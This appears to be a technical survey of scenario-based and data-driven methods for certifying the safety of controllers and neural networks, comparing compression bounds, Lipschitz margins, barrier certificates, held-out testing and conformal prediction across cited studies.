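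In the safe-control study, a drone flies to a goal past obstacles in gusty wind. The drone has six state variables, and each scenario contains 64 random disturbances. The usual method divides the states into cells, estimates ranges for the probabilities of moving between them, and finds a policy that does well even for the worst probabilities in those ranges. For the guarantee to hold, the ranges must contain the true probabilities with high confidence, so they are wide and the result is pessimistic.

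Paccagnan and colleagues used the same method as the training routine inside Pick-to-Learn, but could use much narrower ranges because the guarantee no longer depends on them. With 50 disturbance sequences and β = 0.008, the certified probability of success averaged more than 64%, compared with 38% for the usual method. The policies also succeeded more often in simulation, especially when there were few sequences to learn from.

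A third study designs controllers for linear systems with uncertain matrices. The standard convex method looks for a single Lyapunov matrix that works for all 10,000 sampled systems, and it found none once the uncertainty grew large enough. Pick-to-Learn still returned a controller with a valid bound by solving a non-convex problem for the few systems on its list, each of which could have its own Lyapunov matrix.

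None of these three controllers is a neural network, but the 2025 paper also trains a neural controller that steers two robots through a narrow gap, and computes risk bounds for it. The earlier PAC-Bayes work on the same task gave no risk bounds, probably because they would have taken too much computation.

### Recording the compression set during training

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a neural certificate and build its compression set in the same run. Their scenarios are whole trajectories from randomly drawn starting states, so the designer needs recordings of the system but not its equations.

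For safety over T steps, the certificate is a barrier B with the usual signs on the starting and unsafe states. Unlike in the usual condition, B may rise along trajectories, but any rise in a single step must be less than 1/T of the gap between its lowest value on the unsafe states and its highest value on the starting states.

If the gap is 1 and T is 100, B rises by less than 0.01 per step. After 100 steps it has risen by less than 1, so the trajectory can't have reached an unsafe state. Similar conditions prove that a system reaches a goal, or that it does so while avoiding the unsafe states.

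Training begins with the conditions on the starting and unsafe states, which don't involve trajectories. It then keeps a set C of influential trajectories, empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the trajectory in C with the highest loss and compute the gradient of that loss.
2. Among all trajectories with at least as high a loss, look for one whose gradient is perpendicular to this gradient or points against it.
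3. If there is one, add it to C and take a step that reduces its loss. Otherwise, take a step that reduces the loss found in step 1.

A violated trajectory therefore stays out of C as long as the steps taken for C also help it. If training stalls before the loss reaches zero, an outer loop removes the trajectories in C from the sample and trains again on the rest. The removed trajectories still count towards the bound.

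However, the compression argument has a gap, because the published proof compares the training steps but does not cover when they end. Training stops when the highest loss over all trajectories no longer falls noticeably, and that loss may belong to a trajectory outside C. A second run on C alone would take the same steps but might stop at a different time and return a different network. Fixing the number of steps and restarts in advance, and counting any remaining violations as in the extension of Pick-to-Learn, would close the gap.

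### What the certificate costs

Rickard and colleagues used N = 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵ and repeated each experiment five times. They also tried a much simpler method on the same trajectories, which checks directly whether each one has the desired property, counts the failures and applies a binomial bound.

| Property | State variables | Certificate: bound | Time | Direct check: bound | Time |
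|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 2 | 0.026 | 4.4 h | 0.011 | 2.5 s |
| Avoid unsafe states | 2 | 0.044 | 2.1 h | 0.011 | 6.0 s |
| Reach the goal and avoid unsafe states | 2 | 0.035 | 4.1 h | 0.011 | 6.0 s |
| Avoid unsafe states | 8 | 0.019 | 0.28 s | 0.011 | 2.3 s |
| Avoid unsafe states, in a partly unsafe system | 2 | 0.387 | 9.0 h | 0.038 | 4.4 s |

*Mean results from Rickard and colleagues.*

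In the first three rows, the certificates' conditions held on every new test trajectory. The bounds correspond to compression sets of roughly five to 15 trajectories. The direct check involves no training, so with no failures its bound solves (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵, which gives 0.011. (The paper's text also prints 0.01825, but its table and formula give 0.011.)

The system with eight state variables took the least time, probably because its starting and unsafe states are easy to separate. Rickard and colleagues explain that the running time depends mainly on how many trajectories the outer loop must remove. In the two-dimensional system, trajectories move towards the unsafe states before turning away, which makes a certificate harder to find.

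In the partly unsafe system, only 1.3% of trajectories reached an unsafe state, but the bound was 38.7%. That bound implies a compression set of about 300 trajectories, most of which must have been safe. The outer loop removes everything in C each time, including safe trajectories that influenced training, so the weak bound is probably due more to the algorithm than to the system.

A designer who only wants to know how often the system fails is better served by the direct check, which gave a tighter bound in every case. The certificate's bound also covers trajectories that break the certificate's conditions but are still safe. However, the certificate gives the designer an explicit function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Rickard and colleagues hope to use such functions to design controllers. The deployment monitoring proposed by Cao, Wu and colleagues also needs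 a certificate to monitor.

### Conditions that the trajectories don't test

The risk bound applies to the whole certificate, including its conditions on the starting and unsafe states. The training loss for these conditions is in theory an integral over the relevant regions, but Rickard and colleagues replace it with a sum over a finite set of points, which they describe as dense enough to be accurate. They also use such points to calculate the highest value of B on the starting states, which helps to set the permitted rise per step.

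A narrow spike between the points could therefore make B positive at some starting state, or negative at an unsafe one. By the paper's definition, the certificate would then fail for every trajectory, so its violation probability would be 1 rather than 0.044. The 1,000 trajectories cannot rule this out, because they test only how B changes along the system's motion. The risk is probably greatest in the eight-dimensional example. Even ten points per axis would make a grid of 100 million points, far more than a 0.28-second training run is likely to have processed.

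These conditions involve only the network and known regions, unlike the condition on trajectories. A sound bound or a verifier could therefore check them at every point without the system's equations, although this may take a long time with eight state variables.

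## When do finitely many samples give a guarantee at every input?

A scenario guarantee limits the total probability of the inputs that violate a constraint, but such inputs may still exist. To rule them out, the designer needs a margin at the sampled inputs and a limit on how fast h can change between them.

### From almost everywhere to everywhere

The limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

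|h(θ, x) − h(θ, x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of inputs. Let the distance be the largest difference in any coordinate. The controller with the spike then has L = 200, because its output can rise by 4 m/s² while the distance to the obstacle and the speed each change by only 0.02.

The designer now requires h(θ, xᵢ) ≤ −η at each of the N samples, where η > 0 is the margin. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

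1. If h is convex in θ, so is the tightened constraint, and the scenario theorem applies to it. With confidence 1 − β, the inputs at which h(θ_N, x) > −η have a total probability of at most ε.
2. Suppose h were above zero at some input x*. Over a distance of η/L, h changes by at most η. It would therefore be above −η at every input within η/L of x*.
3. If every such ball of inputs has a probability greater than ε, this contradicts step 1. So x* can't exist, and the specification holds at every input.

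The violation level ε no longer appears in the conclusion, but the confidence parameter β still does, because an unlucky sample can make step 1 false.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues proved the general version, which also covers infinite-dimensional sets of inputs. Suppose every ball of radius r has probability at least g(r), and let g⁻¹(ε) be the radius at which g reaches ε. A solution that violates the limit with probability at most ε can exceed it by at most L · g⁻¹(ε) at any input, so a margin of that size is enough to guarantee the limit at every input.

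They also show why more samples can't replace the margin. Their example is much like the one from Boero and colleagues, in which θ must not exceed any x between 0 and 1. However many samples the designer draws from a continuous distribution, θ equals the smallest one, which is above the robust solution of 0 with probability one. With a margin of 0.01, the solution is the smallest sample minus 0.01, which satisfies the specification as soon as one sample is at or below 0.01. N uniform samples all exceed 0.01 with probability 0.99^N, so 1,375 samples are enough for β = 10⁻⁶.

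The spike doesn't invalidate the argument. Away from the spike, the controller has a margin of 1 m/s², so η/L is 0.005. A ball of that radius centred at a corner of the input rectangle covers only a ten-millionth of the rectangle's area. Even for a fixed controller, getting ε that low takes about 138 million samples, and some of them would almost certainly land on the spike.

Only step 1 uses convexity, so for a network with trainable hidden layers the designer can use a compression bound in that step instead. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues offer another option for problems that consist of m separate convex programs. The designer can solve them all on the same scenarios and keep the best solution, if each program uses β/m in place of β. For example, the designer could pre-train 1,000 sets of hidden layers on other data, solve for the last layer of each, and keep the best result. With ten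 last-layer parameters, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this raises the number of scenarios needed only from 4,764 to 6,145.

### What the margin costs

Requiring a margin generally makes the objective J worse, but in a convex problem the increase is easy to bound. Suppose a known θ₀ satisfies the specification everywhere with a margin of 2, and the designer needs a margin of 0.1. A weighted average of 95% of the robust optimum and 5% of θ₀ has that margin, so J rises by at most 5% of the difference between its value at θ₀ and its value at the robust optimum.

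Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use such a θ₀ to bound the gap between the scenario optimum and the robust one when there is no margin. The bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, the feasible set is part of a disk of radius 1, each scenario is a tangent line at a random angle, and the goal is to maximise the sum of the two coordinates. For 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, their bound is 0.15, but the typical gap is about 0.00003. The bound is so loose here because the Lipschitz argument uses the constraint's maximum rate of change everywhere, even though the constraint hardly changes near the worst angle.

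### How many samples does it take?

Suppose the input is n numbers between 0 and 1, sampled uniformly, with η/L = 0.1, ten parameters and β = 10⁻⁶. In the middle of this unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2. At a corner, the part of the ball inside X is a cube with sides of 0.1, which has probability 0.1ⁿ. So ε has to be about 0.1ⁿ, and Calafiore's formula gives N ≈ 47.6 × 10ⁿ.

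The alternative is a regular grid with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each coordinate. Every input is within 0.1 of a grid point, so h ≤ −η at the grid points implies h ≤ 0 everywhere.

| Input dimension n | ε | Random samples | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 4,764 | 25 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 476,311 | 625 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | about 48 million | 15,625 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 480 billion | 9,765,625 |

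*The exact binomial sum would reduce the random samples by about a third.*

The grid needs far fewer points, and its guarantee has no confidence parameter. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on convexity, so it works for any network, however the designer trained it.

Random sampling takes 47.6 × 2ⁿ times as many points as the grid. The factor 2ⁿ comes from the corners. The designer can reduce it by choosing a better distribution, since the conclusion no longer refers to P. For example, the designer can draw each coordinate uniformly between −0.1 and 1.1 and move any value outside [0, 1] to the nearer end. Every ball then has probability at least 1/6ⁿ. In ten dimensions, this lowers the requirement from 480 billion samples to 2.9 billion, which is still about 300 times the size of the grid.

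The number of samples needed by both methods grows exponentially with the input dimension. A guarantee at every input requires ε to shrink as the dimension grows, so the scenario approach loses its main advantage for high-dimensional inputs. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues think this is inherent in using scenario programs to bound the robust optimum.

What matters is how many dimensions the inputs really vary in. In their fault-detection example for a power network, each disturbance is a signal with 31 frequency components, but one random number determines all of them. A ball of radius r has a probability of at least 0.142r, so the sample size grows like 1/r instead of 1/r³¹. (A grid over that one number would benefit in the same way.)

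### When is random sampling still useful?

A designer who can evaluate h at any input has little reason to sample at random for this purpose. If the formula for h is known, interval bounds on each cell may work better than a single slope limit for the whole of X.

Sometimes the designer can't choose the inputs, for instance because they come from recordings of a vehicle in traffic. P is then usually unknown too, but step 3 needs a lower bound on the probability of every ball, an implicit requirement that Rickard and colleagues point out. The designer can avoid this requirement by checking whether every input in X is within η/L of a recorded one. If so, the grid argument applies, even if the recordings aren't independent.

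The one advantage of random samples is that they still guarantee something if L is wrong. If h is steeper than the designer assumed, a grid proves nothing about the inputs between its points, but the scenario guarantee that the violation probability is at most ε still holds, because step 1 doesn't use L.

### Barrier certificates for unknown systems

This approach is most useful when nobody has the system's equations, since a verifier then has nothing to analyse. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Discrete- and Continuous-Time Systems*, construct barrier certificates from measured data. For a system that moves in discrete steps, each sample is a pair consisting of a state and the state that follows it. Their program minimises a number K, the largest amount by which the certificate breaks any of its conditions at the samples. If K is negative, every sampled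 condition holds with a margin of −K. The certificate is then valid everywhere, with confidence 1 − β, if

K ≤ −L · g⁻¹(ε).

The derivation above requires the minus sign, but Rickard and colleagues omit it when they restate the condition, both in their 2025 preprint and in the published version, *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026). Without it, a certificate could break its conditions at the samples by a small positive amount and still count as proved. Related work includes the minus sign. For example, *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) refers to a "required negative margin" and adds the Lipschitz term to the optimal value before requiring the total to be at most zero.

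In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) extend the method to systems with random noise. Like Kong and colleagues' certificate, their barrier is nonnegative, at most 1 on the starting states and at least λ on the unsafe states, but its expected value may rise by up to c per step. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (1 + cH)/λ. With c = 0.01, H = 100 and λ = 100, that is 98%. Since the noise distribution is unknown, they estimate each expected value from repeated draws at the same state and add a buffer for the error. The 98% is a probability over the noise while the system runs, and the bound itself holds with confidence 1 − β over the data collected beforehand.

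### Training a network with a limited slope

Salamati and colleagues use polynomial barriers, whose coefficients enter the conditions linearly. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, train a neural barrier B and a neural controller together. They call their optimisation a scenario program, but they use a grid instead of random samples, so there is no β. They cover the state space with small boxes and evaluate the conditions at the centres. If r is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest centre, the certificate is valid when K + L · r ≤ 0.

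If this were checked only after training, the check would often fail, because ordinary training doesn't limit L. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* had already criticised such checks in 2022 for giving training little guidance. Anand and Zamani therefore choose limits on the slopes of both networks in advance and enforce them during training. For each network, they build a matrix from its weights, the slope limit and some auxiliary variables. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the network's slope can't exceed the limit. The training loss includes the negative logarithm of the matrix's determinant, a term that grows without bound as an eigenvalue approaches zero. Training must start from weights that satisfy the matrix condition, so the initial weights have to be small.

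The slope of the whole condition also depends on the system. B must not rise from one step to the next. Let L_B and L_g be the slope limits for the barrier and the controller, and let L_x and L_u limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the control input. The change in B over one step then has a slope of at most

L_B · (L_x + L_g · L_u + 1).

In their pendulum example, this is 2 × (1.1 + 22 × 0.01 + 1) = 4.64. The paper gives 4.2, which omits the controller's term. The certificate still holds with the corrected value, but narrowly, because K + 4.64r is about −0.00002 when K = −0.0007637 and r = 0.00016.

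With such a small r, covering the pendulum's state space takes about 48 million square boxes, even though the pendulum has only two state variables. The margin is probably small because the time step is short. The pendulum hardly moves in 0.01 seconds, so a barrier with a limited slope can't fall by much.

At an equilibrium the state doesn't change, so B can't fall and no margin is possible. Anand and Zamani suggest removing a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the training data. The condition is then unproved in that neighbourhood, so the designer should also check that a single step from it can't lead to a state where B is positive. Equilibria are less of a problem for Salamati and colleagues, because their barrier may rise by c per step over a limited number of steps, which leaves room for a margin.

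In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers via Multiple Control Barrier Certificates*, Nejati and Zamani (2023) also obtain guarantees with confidence 1. When no single certificate of the chosen form works, they split the state space and look for a separate certificate in each region.

### Is the Lipschitz constant proved or estimated?

The designer can always prove some value of L for a network, because its weights are known. Multiplying the largest possible slopes of the layers gives 400 for the controller with the spike, which is a valid upper bound but twice the true value. Anand and Zamani's matrix condition also gives a proven bound, usually a much tighter one for deep networks.

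Anand and Zamani assume that L_x and L_u, which bound the slope of the unknown system, are known. (For the pendulum, the values they use can be confirmed from its equations.) If these constants aren't available, they suggest estimating them with a method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996. It measures slopes between sampled pairs of points, fits a probability distribution to the largest ones and extrapolates to the maximum. The estimate may be accurate, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

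*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has the same weakness. It relies on established techniques to bound the slope of a neural barrier. For a system whose controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, the simplest method it suggests is to estimate L from many sampled pairs of states. The paper calls the result a lower bound, but the argument is valid only with an upper bound. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is computable, the paper suggests combining it with the system's. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025), which builds on Anand and Zamani's work, cites both training with Lipschitz bounds and Wood and Zhang's estimator.

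Estimating L from samples brings back the problem that the Lipschitz argument was supposed to solve, because the samples can miss a region where the specification fails. Suppose the spike were part of an unknown system, and an engineer estimated L from 5,000 random pairs of inputs. As before, all 10,000 uniformly drawn points will probably miss the spike. Every measured slope is then zero, so the estimate of L is zero, and the engineer would wrongly conclude from a single satisfied sample that the specification holds everywhere.

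Finitely many samples cannot determine how an unknown system behaves between them, so a guarantee at every input requires outside knowledge. Physical limits, such as a motor's maximum force, may justify a value of L. Samari and colleagues also describe guarantees based on structural properties such as monotonicity. For example, if h never decreases when any input increases, its value at the upper corner of a box is an upper bound for the whole box, so no bound on the slope is needed.

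### Comparison with compression

Rickard and colleagues compared the method of Nejati and colleagues with their own, which trains a neural certificate and records a compression set.

| System | Method | Samples | Guarantee | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor, 2 state variables | Lipschitz-based | 257,149 | safe from every starting state | 0.99 |
| DC motor, 2 state variables | compression | 1,000 | certificate fails on at most 1% of trajectories | 0.99 |
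| Nonlinear system, 4 state variables | Lipschitz-based | 10¹⁹ | safe from every starting state | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Nonlinear system, 4 state variables | compression | 1,000 | certificate fails on at most 2.04% of trajectories | 0.99999 |

*Results from Rickard and colleagues.*

With four state variables, the Lipschitz-based method gave no usable guarantee even with 10¹⁹ samples, because the confidence was only 10⁻³⁰. On the motor, the Lipschitz-based method took 307 seconds and compression took 1.4 seconds, according to the 2026 version. The Lipschitz-based method used 257,149 single steps and compression used 1,000 whole trajectories, so the difference in the amount of data is smaller than it looks.

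The four-dimensional test is also an odd choice for a method that needs a Lipschitz constant L, because one of the system's equations contains the term 0.001 · √|x₁|, whose slope grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. If the state space includes x₁ = 0, no finite L exists and the method doesn't apply. Rickard and colleagues used Wood and Zhang's estimator, which returns a finite number even in that case.

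The compression bounds of 1% and 2.04% are about as low as 1,000 trajectories allow, since the compression sets contain only one and two trajectories. But these bounds still allow the certificate to fail from some starting states, while the Lipschitz-based result for the motor allows no failures if L is correct. More data would lower the 1% bound, but never to zero. Even if one trajectory were still enough to reproduce the certificate, a bound of one in a million would require roughly ten million trajectories.

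## Is a scenario guarantee better than testing the finished network on fresh samples?

For a network with trainable hidden layers, usually not, as long as new samples are cheap. Suppose training is over and θ no longer changes. The designer draws N new inputs from P, and the network satisfies h ≤ 0 at all of them. If V(θ) were above ε, this would happen with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The designer can therefore claim V(θ) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β once

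(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, testing the finished network takes 1,375 fresh samples. That number doesn't depend on convexity, the training method or the number of parameters, so it is enough for a network with ten parameters or a billion. The exact scenario bound requires 3,260 samples for ten variables and about 100.5 million for a million variables.

A good network may still fail a few tests. If it fails k of them, the claimed ε is the largest value for which

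Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≥ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing on fresh samples, known as held-out testing, for data-driven safety analysis. In one of its examples, 138 of 1,500 test trajectories (9.2%) left the region that a model had predicted for them. At confidence 1 − β, with β = 10⁻⁹, this result gives an upper bound of ε = 14.4% on the probability that a new trajectory leaves its predicted region.

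This is the same sum as in the 2008 scenario theorem, with k + 1 in place of d. A network that fails nine of 3,260 fresh tests therefore gets the same guarantee as a ten-variable convex program that satisfies all 3,260 of its scenarios.

### When the data are scarce

Testing needs samples that training hasn't used, whereas a scenario program uses every sample both to fit the design and to guarantee it. This matters when samples are hard to collect, as with test flights or long recordings. Suppose a designer has 200 points in the plane and wants the thinnest strip that contains them, a convex problem with three variables. At β = 10⁻⁶, the scenario theorem gives ε = 9.2%. If the designer instead fits the strip to 100 points and tests it on the other 100, a test with no failures gives a weaker bound of ε = 12.9%. A strip fitted to 100 points misses about 3% of new ones on average, and three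 failures in the test raise ε to 19.5%.

The scenario bound does well here because it is exact for this problem. For more complicated models it is often loose, and a test that measures the violation rate directly can give a better guarantee even with half the data. Dietrich and colleagues compared the two methods on reachable sets, which should contain every state a system can be in at a given time. They described each set with two or three bell-shaped functions, which made the problem non-convex. They had 3,000 samples in total.

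| System | Method | Training samples | Test samples | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 2 state variables | held-out testing | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 10–15 s |
| Oscillator, 2 state variables | scenario bound | 3,000 | – | 0.035 | about 22 min |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | held-out testing | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 | 35–50 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | scenario bound | 3,000 | – | 0.051 | about 5.5 h |

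*Results from Dietrich and colleagues, with β = 10⁻⁹ and the best split they tried for each system.*

The sets were about equally large under both methods, so a larger set doesn't explain the lower ε from held-out testing. The scenario bound took so long because it requires re-solving the problem with each scenario removed in turn. But held-out testing gives a poor bound when the samples are split badly. With 2,990 samples for training and ten for testing, ε was 0.874.

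In the Pick-to-Learn experiments, too, held-out testing gave the worse bound with 200 samples and the better one with 1,000.

Saving data matters much less when a computer can generate inputs freely. Evaluating the braking controller at 1,375 new inputs takes a fraction of a second, so the designer can train it adversarially, with interval bounds or on scenarios, and get the guarantee from the test afterwards. But a fresh test is no better than a scenario program at finding rare failures. The controller with the spike would pass a test on 1,375 uniformly sampled inputs 99% of the time.

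### Testing, retraining and testing again

Suppose a network with a true violation probability of 5% fails 69 of the 1,375 tests. The designer retrains it on those 69 inputs and tests it again on the same samples. In the worst case, retraining corrects the output only very close to each failed input, so the network passes every test but its violation probability is still 5%. The formula would give ε = 1%, but it no longer applies because the network now depends on the test samples.

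Reusing the samples is less harmful if the designer fixes the candidate networks in advance. With m candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is at most mβ. Testing 1,000 candidates on the same samples therefore takes 2,062 samples, compared with 1,375 for one candidate at the same overall confidence. The bound also holds if the designer retrains after every failure, provided that the designer learns only that the network failed, not which inputs failed or how many. The sequence of networks up to the first success is then independent of the samples.

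Usually the designer wants to know where the network failed, so each round needs new test samples. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, round j can use β/(j(j + 1)) as its confidence parameter, because these values add up to at most β over any number of rounds. The tenth round then needs 1,843 samples.

Repetitive scenario design builds fresh testing into the procedure. The designer solves a scenario program with fewer scenarios than the theorem requires, tests the solution on new samples, and starts again with new scenarios if the solution fails. For example, with 1,000 scenarios instead of 3,260, the solution of a fully supported program with ten variables still has V ≤ 0.01 about 54% of the time.

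The test must allow some failures. If it allowed none in 1,375 samples, only about one solution in 6,000 would pass, because optimisation pushes the solution up against the sampled constraints. If it allowed up to about 850 failures in 100,000 samples, roughly a third would pass. The procedure uses more samples in total than a single large program, but each optimisation problem is much smaller, and testing is usually faster than optimising.

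### Scenario programs with very few variables

A scenario program can also check a finished network. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the program's variables describe a set that should contain the network's outputs. The program is convex however complicated the network is, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the hidden layers.

The simplest version has one variable. Let g(y) be the signed distance from an output y to the safe set, negative inside and positive outside. The program

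minimise t, subject to g(f_θ(xᵢ)) ≤ t for i = 1, …, N

finds the smallest enlargement of the safe set that covers every sampled output. Its solution is simply the largest of the N distances. If that is zero or less, the network has passed the test for the original safe set. With one variable, the scenario theorem gives (1 − ε)^N, exactly as in held-out testing.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) provides this check in a Python toolbox, along with a second method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution of distances at once.

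| Network | Required probability | Samples, scenario method | Samples, DKW | Smallest N with (1 − ε)^N ≤ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, 4 inputs | 99.9% | 12,510 | 3,800,452 | 6,905 |
| Classifier for a noisy digit 7 | 99% | 1,251 | 38,005 | 688 |
| TaxiNet, steering a taxiing aircraft | 90% | 126 | 381 | 66 |

*Sample sizes from Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues for β = 0.001; the last column is calculated from the formula.*

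The toolbox uses a general formula for convex programs, so its scenario method draws almost twice as many samples as necessary. Only the small ReLU network met its requirement. TaxiNet reads a camera image and estimates the aircraft's position on the runway. With noise added to the images, the aircraft was supposed to be within 1 m of the centreline after taxiing for 100 m, but the scenario method had to widen this limit by 1.25 m, to 2.25 m. An engineer can see from this how badly the system misses its requirement, but the wider limit doesn't make a 2.25 m deviation acceptable.

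DKW needs more samples but can ignore extreme outputs. The ReLU network's inputs came from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values, and its safe set was a disk of radius 20,000. The scenario method shrank the radius only to about 16,200, while DKW shrank it to about 770. However, the DKW estimate has an error of up to 0.001, so the smaller disk is guaranteed to contain only 99.8% of outputs, not the required 99.9%. For TaxiNet, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%.

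Discarding constraints avoids this loss. For a program with one variable and k discarded constraints, the sampling-and-discarding bound reduces to the binomial formula for a test with k failures. With 38,005 samples of the noisy digit, the designer could drop about 320 of the largest distances and still guarantee 99%.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, use a few more variables to find out where the outputs lie as well as whether they are safe. Their method fits an ellipse around all the sampled outputs, with an objective that rewards distance from the unsafe region and penalises size. The three variables are the ellipse's size and the two coordinates of its centre. For a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of 35 and 30 ReLU units and two outputs, the method needed 291 samples for ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵. Checking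 safety alone would take 110.

The objective must include safety, because the smallest set around the outputs isn't always the most useful. In another of their examples, every output is safe, but the smallest disk around the samples extends into the unsafe region. A larger disk with a different centre stays outside that region, which proves that the outputs are safe with high probability.

The ellipse experiment breaks the theorem's assumptions because Anderson and Sojoudi took the ellipse's shape from the covariance of the same 291 outputs that they used as constraints, so the shape depended on the scenarios. Estimating the shape from a separate batch would fix this. Their longer paper, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, reports much tighter bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks than an earlier method based on worst-case analysis, particularly when the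 noise is large.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses nearly the same calculation, derived differently. The user scores each sample in a calibration set, for example by the distance g, and sets a threshold at a high quantile of the scores. If the threshold is the largest of 99 scores, a new score falls at or below it with probability at least 99%.

That 99% is an average over calibration sets. If the scores have a continuous distribution, 37% of calibration sets (0.99⁹⁹) produce a threshold that covers less than 99% of new samples. A high-confidence guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn requires the distribution of the coverage, which again involves the binomial sum.

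*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) derives the same bound by both methods. The network in the paper estimates from which states three cars can avoid colliding, a problem with nine state variables. Lin and Bansal sampled states that the network classified as safe, simulated each one and counted the collisions. In one case, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states were unsafe, so at least 99.979% of the claimed safe set was safe, with 90% confidence.

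An earlier method accepted only sets with no failures in the sample and certified 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing failures raised the share to 81% at a safety level of 99.974%. Choosing among many candidate sets is a form of repeated testing, but Lin and Bansal used β = 10⁻¹⁶ for this comparison, so the chance of error would be at most 10⁻¹³ even with a thousand candidates fixed in advance.

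*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) points out a mistake in Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation. Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the error rate before seeing the data, but Lin and Bansal calculated it from the observed number of failures, k. Their scenario derivation has the same problem, since the discarding theorem also requires k to be fixed in advance. The resulting bound is still correct, because held-out testing gives the same formula and allows k to be random.

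A valid conformal argument has to cover every possible number of failures at once, which makes the bound slightly looser. With 1,500 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the 2026 paper obtained an average ε of 0.0280 from the conformal argument and 0.0226 from held-out testing. With 15,000 samples, the values were 0.0084 and 0.0073. The paper recommends held-out testing for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the designer wants to learn a set and certify it at the same time.

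### Local checks during operation

If simulation is fast enough, a controller can run such tests while the system operates. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated race in which one drone must overtake another before a gate. The two drones together have 12 state variables. The method starts with a cautious estimate of the region of states from which a learned policy succeeds. When the current state is outside this region, the method places a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and runs simulations from 158 states sampled in the ball. If any simulation fails, the method shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and draws 158 new states. If the current state is inside a ball that passes, the learned policy flies the drone. Otherwise, a slower, model-based controller takes over.

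Smith and colleagues count only the last batch as verification and treat the earlier rounds as construction. Their sample size of 158 comes from the convex formula with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, but 66 samples would be enough for a ball fixed before the last batch. With 158, β is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even a hundred rounds would add little risk of a false claim.

The cautious starting region is less well supported. It depends on limits for how far nearby trajectories drift apart at each of 30 time steps. The proof needs all these limits to hold together, but the sample size only covers each step separately. Treating the limits as 30 variables weakens the guarantee, raising ε from 0.1 to about 0.3.

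In 500 simulated races, the combined method succeeded more often than any alternative tested. But computing a control step took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds available. An ε of 0.1 also allows failure from a tenth of the states in a certified ball, so the checks are more useful for choosing between controllers than for proving safety.

### Computing the violation probability

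Verifiers can bound the violation probability without a confidence parameter. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into boxes and use linear relaxations to prove that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. If the inputs are normally distributed, a formula gives the probability of each box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The two bounds differ by the total probability of the undecided boxes.

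The method repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box. It uses random samples to guess where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, so that it can split boxes along that boundary. A bad guess slows the method down but can't make the bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, the gaps were between 0.015 and 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds. A competing tool, ProbStar, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120, and a basic method that halves boxes along their longest side didn't finish within two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 is almost uninformative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

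Sampling is much faster at this level of precision. About 124,000 random inputs would give an interval as narrow as the best ACAS Xu result at β = 10⁻⁶, and a network with 13,000 parameters can process that many in seconds. However, a box proved safe stays safe under any input distribution, so if the distribution changes, only the probabilities need recalculating.

For higher-dimensional inputs, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether individual ReLU units are on or off instead of splitting the inputs. In each branch, it uses linear bounds on the network to construct two flat-sided regions, one inside the set of safe inputs and one containing it. The probabilities of these regions bound the branch's contribution to the total probability that the output is safe. The method stops once the summed bounds show whether that total is at least the required level, here 95%.

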